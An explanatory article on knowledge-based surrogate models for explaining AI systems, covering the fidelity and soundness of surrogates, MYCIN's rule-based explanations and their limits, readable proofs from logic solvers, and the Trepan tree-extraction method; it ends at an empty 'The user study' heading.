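# Knowledge-Based Surrogate Models for Explaining AI Systems

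## What a knowledge-based surrogate is and what would make it correct

A knowledge-based surrogate is a set of explicit symbols used in place of an opaque AI system to explain why the system behaves as it does. The symbols may be if-then rules, a logic program, a formal vocabulary of concepts, a planning model or a short computer program. The opaque system is often a neural network, which computes its outputs from many numerical weights that rarely mean anything individually. People can read the surrogate, and a separate reasoning program can use it to answer their questions, such as why an applicant was refused a loan, what would have changed the decision, or whether age or sex ever changes the outcome.

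Knowledge-based surrogates combine two branches of AI research. Explainable AI tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. The much older field of knowledge representation and reasoning supplies the symbols and the programs that reason with them.

### Knowledge bases and inference engines

A *knowledge base* is a collection of explicit symbolic statements about a domain, without instructions for using them. An *inference engine*, or reasoner, is a general procedure that draws conclusions from those statements. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto from a 2022 Dagstuhl workshop, contrasts this approach with procedural programming, in which a system consists of specific commands. A bank could write its lending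 policy as a procedure that reads an applicant's income, compares it with a threshold and prints a letter. It could instead put the policy in a knowledge base as a statement such as "an applicant with a steady income and a guarantor qualifies". An inference engine could use that one statement to decide an application, list what an applicant still lacks, or find every customer who already qualifies.

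The division goes back to *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969), which split intelligence into two parts. The "epistemological" part is a representation of the world from which the solutions of problems follow, and the "heuristic" part is the mechanism that finds the solutions and decides what to do. Delgrande and colleagues date the start of the field to that paper.

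They claim several advantages for keeping the two parts separate. The bank can correct, add or delete a statement without changing the engine. Like a database table, the knowledge base does not fix in advance which questions people will ask. The system can also, in principle, justify a conclusion by citing the statements and steps that led to it. Their example is a patient who did not get an effective drug because the knowledge base records an allergy to that class of drugs. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, add that the same processing mechanism can be reused for other areas of knowledge.

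Because the statements have an exactly defined meaning, a logician can also prove that an engine performs *sound inference*, meaning that it derives only what follows from the knowledge base. (Some engines are also complete, meaning that they derive everything that follows.) The soundness proof does not depend on what the statements are about, so one proof covers every knowledge base written in the same language, whether its rules are about loans or drugs.

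Delgrande and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of knowledge-based systems. General reasoning is often computationally hard, and a program written specially to find shortest routes will usually outperform an engine that works from a definition of a shortest route. Some everyday knowledge is also hard to state formally. For example, birds normally fly but penguins normally do not, and decades of research have arguably not shown how to fully represent and reason with such facts. People's knowledge is incomplete, imprecise and sometimes wrong, and so is what they put into a knowledge base. Entering that knowledge remains a serious obstacle in many domains. Because of these difficulties, builders of practical systems may accept an engine that misses some conclusions or draws some unwarranted ones, or they may restrict the language used to express knowledge until reasoning is fast enough.

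The separation between knowledge and reasoning is also not complete. *What is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) argues that the two are intertwined. From a statement A, logic permits the conclusion "A and A", then "A and A and A", and so on without end. These inferences are valid but useless, so an engine needs guidance about which inferences to draw. If programmers put that guidance in special-purpose deduction routines, part of the knowledge is back in procedural form, where a reader of the knowledge base will not find it. The advantages of separation remain, but to varying degrees.

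### Surrogates, global and local

With a surrogate, the domain that the knowledge base describes is no longer lending or medicine. It is the behaviour of another AI system, the *original model*. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) defines a surrogate as a simpler model that approximates a complex one and remains interpretable, so that a user can reason about it directly instead of querying the original. The usual way to build one is to choose, from some class of readable models such as decision trees or rule lists, the model *g* that minimises

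L(g, h) + λR(g).

Here *h* is the original model, L measures how much *g* differs from *h*, R grows with the size of *g*, and λ sets how much agreement with *h* the builder will give up for a smaller *g*.

Another review, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025), treats extracting symbols from an opaque predictor as a form of explanation because it turns something less interpretable into something more interpretable. This is a generous standard, since rules that do not match the original predictor explain nothing about it, however readable they are.

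A *global* surrogate is meant to match the original model over its whole domain, and a *local* one only in the neighbourhood of a particular input. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes that a global surrogate can smooth away differences between distinct regimes of the original's behaviour. A local surrogate provides no information about inputs outside its neighbourhood.

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) illustrates the benefit of separating knowledge from the engine that reasons over it. It starts from a decision tree, which may be a global or local surrogate for another classifier. Each path from the root to a leaf is a chain of conditions that ends in a prediction. REASONX translates each path into a set of linear inequalities and the whole tree into a choice among those sets, then passes the result to a logic engine that has no built-in handling of trees. The user can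 ask for the rule behind a decision, or for the smallest change that would reverse it, and can attach conditions, for example that the person's age must not decrease and their race and sex must stay the same.

The user also does not need to specify the whole input. In a toy example, a tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the warming from a heater lies between 0 and 100 degrees. Given a room at −10 degrees and no information about the heater, the engine can derive that the water is liquid when the heater contributes between 10 and 110 degrees. The same engine can also reason about two models at once, again without a new explanation program. State and colleagues trained one tree on each half of Adult Income, a set of census records labelled by whether the person earns more than $50,000, to mimic a model that its owner retrains over time. For one sample person,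 the capital gain needed to reverse the prediction was just over 5,095.5 under the first model and just over 5,119 under the second. Someone who did exactly what the first model required could therefore still fail under the second.

All these answers describe the tree, though. They apply to the original model only as far as the tree agrees with it, and State and colleagues explicitly assume high agreement. In their own measurements, agreement varied. With trees at most three questions deep, agreement on Adult Income was 92.1 percent for the global surrogate and 94.6 percent for local ones. On a German credit dataset, the figures were 76.7 and 95.2 percent. On a third dataset, the global surrogate had the higher agreement, at 98.3 percent compared with 87.4 percent for local ones, so local surrogates do not always match the original more closely.

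### The doubt in the Dagstuhl manifesto

In their 2023 manifesto, Delgrande and colleagues raised the central question of whether symbolic, rule-based "interpreters" of machine-learning models could supply the explanations that explainable AI seeks. They doubted that anyone could build interpreters accurate enough to base explanations on, and argued that if someone could, the interpreters might as well replace the original models. They concluded that compelling evidence for the approach was still missing.

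It raises a second difficulty, which would remain even if the first were solved. Conclusions that a system reaches by purely symbolic means can also be hard to explain. A formal proof shows why something follows, and a counter-model, a possible situation in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails, shows why something does not. But both can be enormous, or hard for non-logicians to understand.

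Reducing one of these two difficulties makes the other worse. When State and colleagues let their global surrogate for Adult Income grow from three levels of questions to five, agreement with the original rose from 92.1 to 94.8 percent, but the average number of rules describing how a person could get the opposite prediction rose from about four to about fourteen. A bank customer can take in four ways to change a decision, but fourteen is a lot to read for a gain of less than three percentage points in agreement.

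A surrogate can, in principle, agree exactly with a trained network. Long before the present interest in explaining neural networks, Davis and colleagues described every knowledge representation as a surrogate, a stand-in inside the reasoner for something outside it, and asked what each surrogate stands for and how close it comes. They thought perfect fidelity was impossible for things in the natural world, since every description leaves something out, but possible for mathematical objects, which a machine can represent exactly. A trained network with fixed weights is a mathematical object in this sense, because it is a function from inputs to outputs. For a model with finitely many inputs, a table of every input with its output is a perfect surrogate, but nobody can read it. The Dagstuhl doubt is best understood as a doubt about whether a surrogate can be both exact and readable, and assessing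 it requires a precise definition of "accurate".

### Fidelity, soundness and completeness

Suppose a simple lending model uses three yes-or-no features of an applicant, namely a steady income (x1), home ownership (x2) and a guarantor (x3). It approves the loan when the applicant has a steady income and at least one of the other two, or x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3). One possible surrogate, the first, approves when x1 holds, and a second approves when x1 ∧ x3 holds.

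| x1, x2, x3 | Original model | Surrogate "x1" | Surrogate "x1 ∧ x3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 0, 0, 1 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 0, 1, 0 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 0, 1, 1 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 1, 0, 0 | refuse | **approve** | refuse |
| 1, 0, 1 | approve | approve | approve |
| 1, 1, 0 | approve | approve | **refuse** |
| 1, 1, 1 | approve | approve | approve |

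*Fidelity* is the share of tested inputs on which the surrogate and the original give the same output. When tested on all eight inputs, each surrogate matches the original on seven, so both have a fidelity of 87.5 percent.

Yet the two surrogates make opposite errors. A surrogate is *sound for the model* if, on every input, the original model reaches every conclusion the surrogate reaches. It is *complete for the model* if, on every input, the surrogate reaches every conclusion the original reaches. If the conclusion is approval, the surrogate "x1" is complete because it approves everyone the original approves, but it is unsound because it also approves the applicant (1, 0, 0), whom the original refuses. The surrogate "x1 ∧ x3" is sound because the original also approves everyone it approves, but it is incomplete because it refuses (1, 1, 0), the home-owner without a guarantor, whom the original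 approves.

Which error matters depends on what people want from the explanation. The first surrogate will wrongly answer yes to an applicant who asks whether a steady income is enough. The second will give an applicant who wants to know every route to a loan a list with one route missing, though the route it does list works. For a yes-or-no decision like this one, a surrogate that is both sound and complete agrees with the original on every input, so its fidelity is 100 percent on any test.

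Whether a surrogate is sound or complete depends on the conclusion being considered. For refusal, the labels for "x1" are reversed. It is now sound, because the original also refuses everyone it refuses, but incomplete, because it fails to refuse (1, 0, 0). Some published measures capture part of this information. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists fidelity computed separately for each class of output. It also lists the precision of a single rule, which is the share of cases the rule covers in which the original gives the same answer. In the loan example, the rule "if x1, approve" has a precision of three in four, and the rule "if x1 and x3, approve" has a precision of one. A measured precision of one establishes soundness only if the test covered every input.

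Soundness for the model is easily confused with sound inference, which is a property of the engine. Suppose the knowledge base contains the rule "if x1, approve", and a flawless engine applies it to (1, 0, 0). The engine correctly derives "approve" from the rule, but the original model outputs "refuse". As Davis and colleagues observed, sound inference ensures only that the reasoning is not the source of an error; it cannot repair a faulty description. Showing that the surrogate matches the original therefore requires evidence beyond a proof about the engine.

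Terminology varies across the literature. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) calls a set of rules *exhaustive* if, for every input, at most one output is consistent with all of them, and reports that other authors call this property "fidelity" or "completeness". The single rule "if x1 and x3, approve" is not exhaustive in this sense, because it leaves the decision open for the other six applicants. Reading it as a surrogate that refuses those six requires the added assumption that any applicant the rules do not approve is refused.

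### Testing agreement and proving it

Fidelity is easy to measure, which is a large part of its appeal, but it depends on the test inputs. Suppose that 40 percent of a bank's applicants have a steady income and nothing else, and that the rest are spread evenly over the other seven combinations. The fidelity of "x1" drops to 60 percent and that of "x1 ∧ x3" rises to about 91 percent, even though neither the surrogates nor the original have changed.

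With local surrogates, the same effect can hide errors close to the point being explained. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small neural network on artificial two-dimensional data, picked 50 points where the network was almost evenly divided between two classes, and fitted a simple surrogate around each. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094, about twice as high, close to the point being explained. Only about 4 percent of randomly drawn test points fall that close to the centre, so errors there barely affect the overall average.

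A surrogate's agreement with the model may be measured on inputs that could not exist. Methods that build local surrogates commonly generate artificial inputs by adding random noise to a real one. When Burger did this with numerical features from the Adult Income data, about 73 percent of the generated records broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that a capital gain cannot be negative.

Fidelity also differs from accuracy about the world. If the original model rejects applicants who would have repaid, a faithful surrogate must reject them too. This is correct for explaining the model, but it can mislead anyone who uses the surrogate to learn about lending. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical quantities and found that a surrogate could score high on fidelity and still lose the network's predictive advantage over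 simpler models. In several cases the surrogate predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The small part of the network's behavior that a high-fidelity surrogate misses may therefore include whatever made the network worth using.

Ruling out such surprises requires showing that the surrogate agrees with the original on every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes *empirical* surrogates, which have to agree with the original only on a finite set of inputs, from *faithful* ones, which equal it everywhere in the domain of interest. Eight loan applicants fit in a table, but thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion combinations, and a single feature that can take any real value gives infinitely many. Checking every case therefore soon becomes impractical, and agreement has to be proved instead.

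The difficulty of the proof depends on the two models. A program can compare two decision trees by inspecting their leaves, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the trees. Comparing a single tree with an ensemble, in which many trees vote, is NP-hard, which means that no known method handles every case efficiently. The survey credits this result to Vidal and Schiffer, along with a partial solution, a 2020 algorithm that compiles an ensemble into the smallest single tree that gives the same output on every input. That tree may still be too large to read.

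Weaker guarantees are easier to obtain. A builder can require exact agreement only on plausible inputs, which leaves out the people with negative capital gains. A builder can also aim for rules that are sound for the model but do not cover everything it does. A third option is to prove something about a single decision instead of copying the whole model. An abductive explanation does this by finding a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. For the applicant (1, 1, 0), that set is the steady income and the home.

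## MYCIN: explanations from a rule base kept apart from its inference engine

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that gives advice in a narrow field using rules obtained from human experts. Researchers at Stanford University developed it in the 1970s to help physicians identify the bacteria behind serious infections and choose drugs against them. MYCIN explained its advice by displaying the rules that had produced it. It was therefore not a surrogate, whose rules stand in for another model and may not match it. This makes MYCIN a good test of how much a readable knowledge base can explain when fidelity is not in doubt.

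### Rules, goals and questions

A MYCIN rule links a few findings to a conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives the example of a rule for identifying *Neisseria*, a genus that includes one cause of meningitis. If an organism is round and Gram-negative (it does not retain a certain laboratory dye), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The number is a *certainty factor*, which expresses how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

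The inference engine works by *backward chaining*, which means it starts from a question and looks for facts that would settle it. To identify an organism, it collects the rules that draw conclusions about the organism's identity and checks their conditions. A condition it cannot yet settle becomes a new goal with its own rules, and the process repeats until the engine needs a fact that only the user can supply. The engine stores these steps in a tree, with each new goal below the rule that needed it.

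MYCIN produces explanations by reading this tree. The WHY command moves up the tree from a question to the goal behind it, and HOW moves down from a conclusion to its grounds. MYCIN can display any rule in English because its developers wrote all the rules with a library of about 60 building blocks and gave each block an English template. An expert who adds a rule made of the same blocks does not have to write an explanation for it.

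Scott and colleagues reproduce part of a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, then shows Rule 037 in two parts. Three conditions already hold: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). The remaining condition is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that also holds, there is strong evidence (again 0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

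A second WHY moves the explanation up one level. MYCIN needs the category to identify the organism, and it prints Rule 003, which connects the two. The physician then asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, and MYCIN cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). MYCIN had listed facultative as established when it was only the more likely of two possibilities, and the physician could find this out with a single command. When the physician asks the same about the Gram stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and cites question 11.

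Users could also ask questions in ordinary English, such as why MYCIN had not reached some conclusion. MYCIN would look for rules that could have led to it and report which condition had blocked them. But a separate routine handled each type of question, with no general logic behind them. To find out whether two organisms had the same identity, the user had to ask about each one and compare the answers. The routines also read only the rules, and programmers had built knowledge of how the inference engine worked into each routine by hand.

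According to *Explanation as a Topic*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's book about the project, a survey of 200 physicians found that they considered good explanations the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. The survey did not test whether MYCIN's explanations helped physicians.

Because MYCIN's rules were separate from its engine, the Stanford group could remove the medical knowledge and keep the rest as EMYCIN, a general tool for building expert systems. Developers used it to build PUFF, which interpreted lung-function tests with rules obtained from a lung specialist, and SACON, which advised engineers on using structural-analysis software. WHY and HOW also worked in the new systems because they displayed whatever rules the engine was using.

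### What the rules left out

The limits of these explanations became clear when William Clancey, a member of the group, tried to teach with them. His program GUIDON used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students, on the theory that students could understand rules that came from experts. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey describes his surprise at how little the explanations could help students.

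One of his examples is a rule that treats alcoholism as evidence that either of two bacteria is causing a patient's meningitis. It has five conditions, in this order: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic, but MYCIN's engine checks them from first to last, so the order controls what it investigates and asks. It establishes whether the patient has meningitis before it checks whether the meningitis is bacterial, a sensible strategy of going from the general to the specific. If the patient is a small child, the age condition fails and the engine stops evaluating the rule before it reaches the last condition, so MYCIN doesn't ask whether the child drinks.

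A user who typed WHY would see all five conditions, but not that their order was a plan or that one of them was there only to prevent a silly question. The knowledge base contained this strategy, but in a form that the explanation routines could not detect. This illustrates Davis and colleagues' point that knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate completely.

Other regularities in MYCIN's behaviour had no medical meaning. The engine tried competing rules in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, that was only because the alcoholism rule had a lower number. A student trying to learn diagnosis from the sequence of questions could not tell this arbitrary order from the deliberate ordering inside the rules.

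The rules also left out the medical reasons behind them. Clancey's best-known example is the rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but neither fact is in the rule. Someone who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for instance when the infection could kill the child and stained teeth are the lesser harm. The certainty factors in rules about causes also hid a judgment, because they generally combined how probable a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing a treatment.

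Clancey kept the rules and added the reasons for them separately. He decided against rewriting the rules to include every causal step, partly because the detail has no natural end. A full account of tetracycline, for example, soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Physicians also often cannot observe the intermediate steps. They usually infer how a bacterium entered the body from the diagnosis, so they cannot use that step to reach the diagnosis. Clancey wrote a program that linked each of MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis to a stage in the usual course of an infection. For the alcoholism rule, the program explained that alcoholism allows organisms from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs and leaves the patient more open to infection.

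Clancey (1993) writes in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that in the 1970s the group saw such reasons as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 he regarded them as after-the-fact accounts of why somebody wrote the rule. They help people interpret and improve the rule, but do not prove it correct.

### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

Clancey and his colleagues reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, to make the strategy visible. They spent many hours with the people who had written the rules, working out what each condition was for. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes the resulting diagnostic strategy, which consists of 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 *metarules*, which determine when to carry out which task. None of the tasks or metarules mentions medicine.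 For example, one metarule is to pursue any unusual causes of a disease, and a separate body of medical knowledge lists those causes.

In a consultation about a patient called Mary, NEOMYCIN asks whether she has a fever. When the user types WHY, it replies that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection and that fever is strongly associated with infection. Ten questions later, it gives the same kind of answer about tuberculosis, because it is applying the same task to a different hypothesis. The user can also ask for an abstract version that describes only the strategy.

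Hasling and colleagues report that, in trials, people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy. They do not say how they ran the trials or how many people took part, so this is weak evidence about who benefits. They also found that NEOMYCIN could not explain anything left in ordinary program code, so they had to turn two basic functions inherited from MYCIN, one for acquiring data and one for applying rules, into tasks and metarules. NEOMYCIN still could not explain why its metarules came in a particular order. Clancey had found the same gap in MYCIN, one level lower.

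XPLAIN, a system William Swartout developed at MIT, addressed the missing reasons. Swartout (1983) compares an expert system to someone who bakes a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The system's designers know the reasons but leave them out of the program because it runs correctly without them.

To find out what users ask, Swartout first had medical students and fellows run an existing program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. In these sessions, held in the spring of 1979, they asked questions aloud while he answered and taped them. The trials were informal and he did not formally analyze the results, but he saw three main types of question. Some users wanted to know how the program calculated a number. Others asked why its advice was reasonable, for example why it recommended temporarily lowering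 the dose for a patient about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. Others did not understand the program's questions. One wondered whether "stable" kidney function could include function that was abnormal but not changing.

The older program could answer only the questions about method. To answer the questions about reasons, Swartout had another program write the advisor. This program starts from an abstract goal and refines it step by step into working code, using two separate bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* contains facts, such as that digitalis and low blood potassium can both disturb the heart's rhythm. The *domain principles* contain methods, such as how to allow for patients who are unusually sensitive to a drug. XPLAIN records which facts and principles led to each piece of code, and its explanation routines use this record when a physician asks for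 a justification. XPLAIN did not attempt the questions about meaning, whose answers depend on how a particular user understands a word. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as a general weakness of the period, in which explanations based on traces typically ignored the user's situation.

XPLAIN's method does not work on a trained neural network, because nobody derived the network's weights from medical principles and so there is no derivation to record. Like MYCIN's rules, rules extracted from a network can therefore describe exactly what the system does without including the reasons for it.

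### When a correct proof is hard to read

MYCIN's chains of rules were at least short, whereas modern reasoning programs may go through thousands of steps. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* that these systems can hardly count as explainable just because they are symbolic.

In answer set programming, for example, users describe a problem with rules, and a general solver finds the solutions, called answer sets. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) surveys 15 methods for explaining the results. Its running example is a 25-year-old donkey, where donkeys over 10 count as old. The owner sells every old donkey that is not a musician, and every donkey the owner does not sell becomes a musician. These rules have two answer sets, one in which the owner sells the donkey and one in which it becomes a musician.

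Suppose the solver returns the first, and the user asks why the donkey is sold. One tool, s(CASP), outputs the explanation that it is an old donkey and there is no evidence that it is a musician. It then justifies the lack of evidence by assuming that the donkey is sold, so the explanation is circular even though every step follows the rules. The user has to infer from this circularity that the rules allow either outcome and the solver happened to return this one. Another tool, xclingo, shows only that the animal is a donkey and old. This is easier to read, but it could lead the user to think that the rules require every old donkey to be sold.

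If the user adds a rule that no donkey over 21 may be a musician, only the sale remains possible. A *contrastive* method, which explains why one thing happened instead of another, can then identify the new rule as the reason, because without that rule the donkey could have become a musician.

In their survey, Eiter and colleagues found more explanation methods than working tools, and most of the tools cover only part of the language. Of the eight tools they compare, two handle rules that count or add things up, and only one, a debugging tool, handles preferences that the solver should satisfy where possible. Short explanations for large programs remain an open problem. They cite one promising result from 2026, in which Saribatur and colleagues found that simplifying explanations by grouping details together helped understanding, while leaving details out reduced mental effort.

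Many questions about answer sets can be restated as asking why a set of requirements has no solution. For example, to ask why the donkey is sold, one can forbid the sale, keep everything else fixed and ask why no answer set remains. Several kinds of modern solver can produce a proof that no solution exists, which another program can check. These proofs are not meant for people to read, as they contain long intermediate results and often refer to variables the software added while translating the problem.

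In *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025) convert such proofs into sequences of small steps. Their method removes each result about the added variables and passes its reasons to the later steps that relied on it. It replaces the solver's internal constraints with the ones the user wrote and drops steps that nothing later depends on. It then removes results that involve several variables, so that each remaining step establishes something simple, such as which numbers can still go in one cell of a Sudoku. Optionally, it also searches for the smallest set of reasons for each step.

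They tested the method on 100 Sudokus without a solution, 100 scheduling problems with impossible deadlines and 102 example models containing deliberate errors. They compared it with an earlier method that builds an explanation one step at a time without starting from a proof. The table gives averages for the Sudokus and scheduling problems.

| Method | Sudoku: steps | Sudoku: constraints in hardest step | Scheduling: steps | Scheduling: constraints in hardest step |
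|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted proof | 85.9 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 2.7 |
| Converted proof with smallest sets of reasons | 62.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Earlier method | 37.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The basic conversion was about 100 times faster than the earlier method on these problems, and even the slowest variant was at least 10 times faster. The earlier method also ran out of time or memory on 29 of the 102 example models. All the explanations in the table are logically valid, but their average length for the scheduling problems ranges from about two steps to 24, so validity puts almost no limit on how much a person has to read. Bleukx and colleagues counted steps and constraints but did not test readers, so it is still unknown whether a 63-step explanation of a Sudoku helps anyone understand it.

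Another option is to have a neural network describe the proof in plain English, but the network can invent facts. MYCIN largely avoided this risk because its English came from fixed templates filled in from its rules and records. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) presents a way to check for invented facts. Its certificates are machine-checkable proofs about financial compliance procedures, for example that a process can get from one named stage to another. One small network writes a description of the certificate, and a second network tries to reconstruct the certificate from the description alone. An ordinary program then compares the reconstruction with the original. If the reconstruction contains anything that the original does not, the description fails.

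On 420 test certificates, 90.0 percent of the descriptions passed. The researchers also tried four general language models, two from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5.3) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6). They tested all 16 pairings of writer and reconstructor, and the best reached 76.1 percent. The comparison favours the small networks because, for many certificates, their system generated descriptions with 37 different settings and kept the one whose reconstruction recovered the most of the original, while the language models had one attempt. With the system's best single setting, only 61.7 percent of its descriptions passed. On styles of description not seen in training, the full system's pass rate was 82.4 percent.

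The check can also reject correct descriptions and accept faulty ones. The second network failed on 3.6 percent of descriptions known to be correct, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues call 90.0 percent a lower bound. They acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out the opposite error, in which the network might reconstruct the right certificate from a vague or faulty description. Choosing among 37 descriptions with the help of the same network makes this error more likely.

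Of the 42 descriptions that failed, 20 assigned a stage to the wrong part of the proof, 14 left stages out, and 8 misdescribed the proof's structure, for instance by presenting a repeating cycle as the path leading to it. Most contained just one error, but a compliance officer who cannot read the certificate could not spot it. Staff responsible for the procedures found the descriptions understandable and suitable for compliance reports. Rodriguez and colleagues left a formal reader study for later.

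## Trepan: a decision tree that copies a neural network, with and without an ontology

MYCIN could explain its reasoning by printing the rules it ran on. A trained neural network has no such rules, so anyone who wants readable rules has to work them out from its behaviour. Trepan, an algorithm that Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik presented in 1995, has a network label many inputs and then grows a decision tree that reproduces the labels. It was an early and influential method of this kind. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* now analyses 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from opaque predictors.

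### How Trepan grows a tree

Programs that learn decision trees usually start from a fixed table of examples with known answers. They choose the question that best separates the classes, split the examples by their answers and repeat the process on each part. Every split leaves fewer examples for the next question, so the lower parts of the tree may rest on a handful of cases. Trepan avoids this shortage by using the network as an *oracle* that can label any input, including invented ones. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, give the procedure in these steps:

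1. The network labels the training examples, and Trepan uses these labels instead of the true ones.
2. Trepan places the root of the tree in a queue of nodes waiting for a test.
3. It takes the most promising node from the queue, generates extra inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node, and has the network label them too.
4. It compares the possible tests on these inputs and keeps the best one.
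5. Each outcome of the test becomes a new node. If the network puts almost all the inputs there in one class, the node becomes a leaf with that label. Otherwise it joins the queue.
6. Trepan repeats steps 3 to 5 until the queue is empty or the tree reaches a size limit.

Most tree-learning programs grow a tree one branch or one level at a time. Trepan grows it *best-first*, so if the tree is limited to ten tests, those tests are placed where they were expected to improve the tree most.

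To compare tests, Trepan generally uses *information gain*, the amount by which a test reduces uncertainty about the network's output. The uncertainty in a set of inputs S is its entropy,

H(S) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

where p_c is the share of S that the network puts in class c. With two classes, entropy is 0 if all the inputs belong to one class and 1 if they divide equally. If a feature X splits S into parts S_1, S_2 and so on, its information gain is

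IG(X, S) = H(S) − Σ (|S_j| / |S|) H(S_j).

The lending model from the first section approves three of the eight possible applicants, which gives an entropy of 0.954. A split on steady income produces one group in which the model refuses everyone (entropy 0) and another with three approvals and one refusal (0.811). Their average entropy is 0.406, so the gain is 0.549. A split on home ownership or on a guarantor gains only 0.049, so the tree splits on income first.

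Applicants with a steady income then need a home or a guarantor, which an ordinary tree would check with two more tests. Trepan needs only one, because it also allows *m-of-n tests*, which check whether at least m of n conditions hold. Here the test is "at least one of home ownership and a guarantor". Confalonieri, Galliani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Knowledge-driven Distillation and Explanation of Black-box Models*, discuss a more general form in which each condition carries its own number of points. An m-of-n test is the special case in which every condition is worth one point. Florida's score sheet for felonies, for example, uses the general form. It gives 16 points for cocaine possession as the main offence and 18 for a moderate injury to a victim, and prison is compulsory above 44 points. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest that a points system shows more clearly which factors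 matter and how much, while a tree is easier to follow for a single case.

Trepan's trees can predict better than trees learned from the true answers, even though they copy the network's mistakes. In the 2021 experiments by Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, a Trepan tree correctly classified 86.0 percent of patients in a heart-disease dataset, compared with 82.0 percent for a tree that the standard program C4.5 learned from the data. On a loan dataset, the figures were 82.4 and 80.5 percent. The C4.5 trees were also much more complex, by a measure that combines the number of leaves with the number of branches. One likely reason is that the network's labels smooth over odd cases in the data, which C4.5 would try to fit. The invented inputs also give Trepan more examples to learn from.

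### Trepan Reloaded

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues suspected that people would find a tree easier to read if its tests used general concepts instead of specialised ones. Their extension, Trepan Reloaded, measures how general a concept is using an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of a domain's concepts and how they relate. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) gives the example of a university ontology in which every professor is a researcher with a tenured position and every researcher is a person with a PhD. "Person" is therefore more general than "researcher", which is more general than "professor".

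Trepan Reloaded measures how specific a feature X is by its *information content*,

IC(X) = 1 − log |sub(X)| / log |sub(T)|,

where |sub(X)| is the number of concepts at or below X in the ontology T, and |sub(T)| is the number in the whole ontology. It then reduces the information gain of specific features:

IG′(X, S) = (1 − IC(X)) · IG(X, S).

In a sample ontology with 13 concepts, "entity" has 12 concepts at or below it and "loan applicant" has two (itself and the empty concept). The information gain of a test on "entity" is multiplied by about 0.97, and that of a test on "loan applicant" by about 0.27. A test as specific as "loan applicant" would therefore need more than three times the information gain of one as general as "entity" to be chosen over it.

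A feature missing from the ontology gets a gain of zero and cannot appear in the tree, however much the network depends on it. The loan ontology used by Confalonieri and colleagues had no concepts for credit history or education, so their tree could use neither. Gender ranked as more general than being married or self-employed and became the first test, so its place at the top of the tree partly reflects the ontology. The researchers suggest that extracted trees could help people notice when a model discriminates, for example by gender. An auditor using this tree for that purpose could overestimate the role of gender in the network's decisions and could not see the role of credit history.

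### The user study

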